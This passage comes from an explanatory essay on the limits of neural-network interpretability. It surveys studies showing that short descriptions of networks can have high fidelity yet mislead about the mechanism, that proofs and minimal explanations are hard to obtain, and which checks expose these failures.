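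### The microprocessor reply and how to test it

The essay that treats deep learning as a search for programs responds to such failures by citing a 2017 study, in which Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran Atari games. They could measure or disable each transistor and see which games still worked, but this did not reveal how the processor operated. One transistor may help to calculate the score, draw a figure and play a sound, so the processor looks disorderly at this level even though it only runs programs. On this view, polysemantic neurons may be a sign that researchers are examining a network at the wrong level.

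Several results in small and large models support the reply. Researchers found the algorithm for hierarchical equality only after they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer, and thousands of arithmetic neurons that seem separate look more orderly when described as operations on a helix.

But the analogy is circular, because it presupposes that a network has a program to find. Engineers designed the microprocessor to execute programs, whereas a network's training only rewards accurate predictions. Even the right level of description may not be short. An Atari game takes up a few kilobytes of machine code, which is much shorter than a record of every transistor but much longer than a one-line rule. A language model's program, if it has one, could run to billions of lines and consist mostly of exceptions.

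No failure could refute the reply as it stands, because its supporters can always try another level. It becomes testable only if they name a level in advance, along with a maximum length, a required fidelity and a set of inputs that includes rare cases. A description that met these conditions and correctly predicted the effects of new interventions would support the reply. A description that worked only on common inputs, or needed a new clause for every few additional examples, would count against it.

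Repeated failure to find short programs would also be informative if the method had already recovered known programs from comparable networks. Researchers could train large networks on ordinary text mixed with tasks whose programs are known, so that the weights were as disorderly as those of a normal language model, and verify that the networks had learned those programs. If a method reliably recovered them but found nothing of similar length for the language model's other abilities, searching at the wrong level would no longer be a convincing explanation for the failure.

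Sparse models offer another test because their circuits are comparatively easy to measure. If the reply is right, then as models become more capable, the circuit for a given task should stay about the same size, apart from additions that handle cases the smaller models got wrong. If circuits keep growing as researchers test them on rarer inputs, the task probably has no short mechanism, at least in these models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

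## What goes wrong when no short and faithful description exists

An analyst can nearly always write a short description of a network, even when no good one exists. The network's function may need a long description, so every short one leaves something out. The function may be simple while the mechanism that computes it is complicated. Or several short descriptions may fit equally well but describe different mechanisms. In each case, a high fidelity score may lead the analyst to a false conclusion.

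### A simple rule with unstructured exceptions

Suppose a network has ten binary inputs and outputs "x1 AND x2", except on 51 of the 1,024 possible inputs (5%), where it outputs the opposite. The exceptions follow no pattern. The rule "x1 AND x2" takes ten bits to write down, six to pick the pair of inputs and four to pick the function, and it matches the network on 95% of inputs, which is its fidelity.

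To reach 100%, the description has to specify the exceptions. At ten bits each they would take 510 bits, but their order doesn't matter, and a code that exploits this needs only

log2(number of ways to choose 51 inputs out of 1,024) ≈ 290 bits.

With 20 inputs the rule grows by two bits, but 5% of the inputs now means about 52,000 exceptions, which take about 300,000 bits.

| Description | Bits, 10 inputs | Bits, 20 inputs | Fidelity |
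|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | about 72.5% |
| x1 AND x2 | 10 | 12 | 95% |
| The rule and all exceptions | about 300 | about 300,000 | 100% |
| Truth table | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

Any description short enough to read therefore leaves out almost all the exceptions. These exceptions, which make up the other 5%, are as much a part of the network's function as the rule is. They aren't noise, because the network gives the same unexpected output every time it receives one of these inputs.

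Average fidelity also depends on how often the exceptions appear in the test. If each exceptional input appears a tenth as often as each ordinary one, the rule's measured fidelity rises to 99.5%. If people later use the same network where each exceptional input appears ten times as often as each ordinary one, the same rule's fidelity drops to about 66%. The rule's fidelity on the exceptions is zero in both settings.

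An analyst can test whether the exceptions have structure by looking for a pattern in half of them and checking it on the other half. A pattern that holds there shortens the description, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the exceptions lack structure.

### Simplified models that diverge on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) compared simplified versions of networks with the originals to measure what simplification leaves out. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting at most ten deep. The networks then had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. They made no errors on familiar bracket structures and almost none on new ones. On strings nested more deeply than in training, they were right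 about 75% of the time.

The team then simplified the way the second layer decides where to attend. An attention head compares a list of numbers from the current position with a list from each earlier position. Using 1,000 training strings, the team found the directions in which these lists vary most and discarded the rest. Four were enough to match the original model's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar structures. On new structures, the simplified version's predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly perfect.

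An analyst who tested only familiar strings would conclude that the head uses only these four directions, and would wrongly predict that the network fails on new structures. The strongest directions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. This is often enough for familiar strings, but the network needs finer distinctions for other strings.

A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. The team made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on every test set except the deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better. The original made some of its errors because it also attended to other brackets, so an analyst who relied on the simplified version would overestimate the network's accuracy.

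The pattern partly held for computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The effect was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, cut agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in a language the network wasn't trained on.

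These simplified versions are smaller networks rather than formulas, but any rule based on only four directions leaves out what the other directions contain. The networks were small, and choosing the directions from more varied data might close part of the gap.

### What a short proof can guarantee

Testing a network on samples can miss rare inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much of a network's accuracy they could prove from a description of its mechanism. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

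The mechanism has a short description. A single attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, and the network outputs the number that receives the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4.

In this study, a proof is a calculation on the weights that yields an accuracy the network is certain to reach. Wherever the description doesn't cover some part of the network, the calculation has to assume the worst possible values for that part. The team tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

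| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking combinations of three numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof uses the structure of the attention head to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix those numbers. The shorter proofs use more of the description and treat parts of the calculation separately, assuming the worst case for each.

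The networks are the same in every row. A guarantee of 70.2% means that the shorter proof can't rule out errors on about 30% of inputs, though the actual error rate may be lower. The guarantees were tighter for networks that fitted the description better, even among proofs of the same type.

The biggest obstacle was that small unexplained remainders add up. In the matrix that determines attention, the component for the size of a number was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so "attend to larger numbers" describes this matrix almost completely. But the matrix is a product of four others. When the team approximated each one separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

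Suppose a value passes through 20 steps, each of which multiplies it by a factor that may be off by 10%. If the errors are independent, the result is typically off by about 45%. If they all push upwards, it is almost seven times too large. To rule out that case, one needs a reason why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short, readable reason exists. An analyst could then describe every part almost completely and still be wrong to conclude that these descriptions together reliably describe the whole. The networks Gross and colleagues studied lacked the MLP layers and layer normalisation of ordinary transformers, so the problem could be worse in practice.

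### The same picture from a tangled network

A description can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about the mechanism. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and one can draw each neuron's activity as a picture too.

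One network from the website Picbreeder generates an image of a skull. Visitors to the site picked their favourites among 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to reproduce the skull. Its image is effectively identical to the original.

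The two networks have very different internal patterns. The evolved network uses only 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in its early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output is symmetric, and the neurons show a patchwork that looks little like a skull.

The team then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, varying some weights changed the height of the mouth or made one eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense.

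The skull therefore has a fairly short description, which the evolved network follows and the trained one does not. An analyst who looked only at the trained network's outputs could write a formula that draws half a skull and mirrors it, find that its fidelity was nearly 100%, and conclude that the network works this way. If it did, a change to the weights would affect both halves alike, but it does not. Looking only at the neurons could instead lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the function is complicated.

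One objection is that the trained network might look orderly in other coordinates, as the network for hierarchical equality did. Kumar and colleagues examined one alternative set of coordinates. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the neurons are grouped. The trained network's skull still lost its structure, while the evolved network's skull varied in meaningful ways. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the disorder, but the trained network could still have a more complicated hidden order.

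The comparison covers only a few small networks, and the evolved ones had gone through a long process of human selection. It is still a hypothesis that language models are similarly tangled. As a hint that they may be, the paper reports that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten each time when adding three chickens, two ducks and four geese. The kind of object evidently affected the sum, but six answers can't show whether the model used separate mechanisms or a single one that was disrupted by the mention of animals.

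### Several descriptions that fit equally well

Even a causal test of the mechanism may not lead to a single answer. For example, XOR, the parity of two bits, can be computed as "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)" or as "(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)". The two formulas always give the same output but use different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, "a OR b" and "a AND b" in the first formula are both 1, while "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a" in the second are both 0.

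Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR. They listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they looked for logic gates that matched the activity of its neurons, and found 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

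The other search started from two candidate algorithms. The team assigned each intermediate variable to a group of neurons, then tested the assignment by giving the variable and its neurons the values they would have on another input. The assignment passed if the algorithm and the network always gave the same output afterwards. Across the two algorithms, 159 assignments passed, with at least one for each algorithm.

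An analyst who found one of these explanations would see no errors and could easily conclude that it was the only one. The totals are somewhat inflated as a measure of disagreement, because the team also counts two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But two different algorithms passed the causal test on the same network, so some explanations disagree about the computation itself.

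Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

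Yavuz (2026) found similar alternatives in three language models with one to two billion weights, as reported in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* The models answered two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("France" in this example), while the same change to 12 random neurons never did.

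He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer. The whole group changed it in 28 questions, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it alone. It would therefore be misleading to report that "these 12 neurons" produce the answer. However, this is weaker evidence for rival mechanisms than the XOR result, because the subsets did not have to reproduce the whole computation.

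The analyst's choices can also determine the result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to predict "Mary" after text such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Of the 15,840 combinations of settings Mahale ran, all taken from published software, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and each circuit was turned into a standard statement for regulators. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common to the late layers.

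Mahale tested one model on one task and found that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Pairs of circuits disagreed in their outputs about 40% of the time, so they can't all have been faithful to the model. Much of the variation may therefore come from poor circuits rather than equally good ones. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the method finds some real structure.

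Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if people can use it to predict and control what the network does. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. However, rival explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and changes already tested, and anyone who wants to edit the network needs to know which explanation will still hold afterwards.

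In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work the same way without choosing a description of either. They create variants of each network that should share its mechanism, then check whether the network's internal activity is more similar to its variants' than to the other network's. A score of 0 means each network always resembles its own variants more, and 1 means there is no consistent difference.

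To test the method on cases with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Those with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with those that used counting. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with one another, Pythia models scored 0.92 with one another, and the score between the two families was 0.13. The comparison of language models depends partly on earlier interpretations, because Sun and Toneva used published circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter.

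### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Choosing the smallest explanation won't always settle such disagreements. In the XOR experiments, preferring sparse circuits still left more than one candidate. The smallest explanation is also hard to find. Mahale divides GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections, so the number of possible circuits has nearly 10,000 digits. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Adolfi and colleagues that finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable, meaning that any method would probably take impractically long on the hardest cases.

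Similar results exist for explanations of single answers. A set of input features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same answer whatever values the other features take. For "x1 AND x2" with x1 = 0, x1 alone is sufficient. If x1 and x2 are both 1, the only sufficient set contains both features.

When features have two values, an exhaustive search must consider each feature as fixed, free with the value 0, or free with the value 1. That gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, cases for 20 features and about 10^19 for 40. Checking even one candidate set is NP-complete for neural networks, as *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) points out, so no known method is fast in every case.

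Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. Under standard assumptions, the search would sometimes take exponentially many checks, even if each check were instant. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is just as hard for networks that add up the outputs of small subnetworks, each receiving only a fixed, small number of features. Limiting how many features can interact at once therefore doesn't make the smallest sufficient set easy to find.

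Finding an explanation can be hard even when it doesn't have to be the shortest one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) considers sets of features whose change can alter the output, and requires only that no features can be removed from the set without losing this property, even if smaller sets exist. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always find such a set for a neural network in polynomial time.

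These results concern the worst case. The proofs typically build a network whose weights encode a hard logic puzzle, so any method that always found the explanation would also solve the puzzle. Training may rarely produce such networks. Refaeli and colleagues also found two ways around the difficulty. One works when the interactions have limited overlap. The other requires a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which the guarantee must hold even if each subnetwork receives its own values for the free features. The resulting sets can be larger than necessary, but in tests on nine benchmarks they were much smaller than those from standard methods.

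Nothing guarantees that trained networks are easy cases. In practice, an analyst can seldom prove that a description is the shortest, but can still test one that somebody has found.

### Checks that expose these failures

Plotting fidelity against description length shows more than a single score does. For a network that computes exactly "x1 AND x2", fidelity jumps to 100% at ten bits. With the unstructured exceptions, it reaches 95% at ten bits and then gains about 0.1 percentage points for every six additional bits. This slow climb suggests that the longer descriptions store individual cases. The compact proofs give a stricter version of this curve, with guaranteed accuracy in place of fidelity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a mechanism. A plot based only on outputs would not reveal the tangled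 skull, because the short formula has perfect fidelity.

Tests need to target rare inputs because a random sample can miss them. If a description fails on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no failure. Finding at least one with 95% probability takes about 30,000 inputs. Testing each unusual kind of input separately, and reporting the lowest fidelity as well as the average, is more efficient. Shifted inputs, such as new bracket structures or images that pair the wrong digit and vehicle, can also distinguish between descriptions that agree on familiar data.

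Causal interventions test the mechanism, but their results depend on the replacement values. In a model with 600 million weights, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model depended on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

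Researchers also disagree about when to trust an intervention. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing activity along a chosen direction can create an illusion by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that reasonable explanations can also count as illusions under that definition, and they attributed the reported cases to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated its method (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*). An analyst can reduce the risk of an illusion by predicting the effects of several kinds of replacement and then testing them.

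Comparing repeated training runs shows which parts of a description apply to only one network and which apply more generally. All 151 networks of Gross and colleagues found the largest number in the same way, whereas the networks for modular addition shared a general formula but used different frequencies. Exceptions to a description that recur in every run probably come from the training data, while those that change from run to run depend on the random start or the order of the examples.

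Even when separate training runs yield the same description, it may be wrong, because an analyst may misread every network in the same way. The conflicting accounts of networks that combine permutations suggest that this can happen. Repeating the analysis with other methods is therefore as important as repeating the training. For large language models, it is often the only practical option, because dozens of training runs would be extremely expensive.
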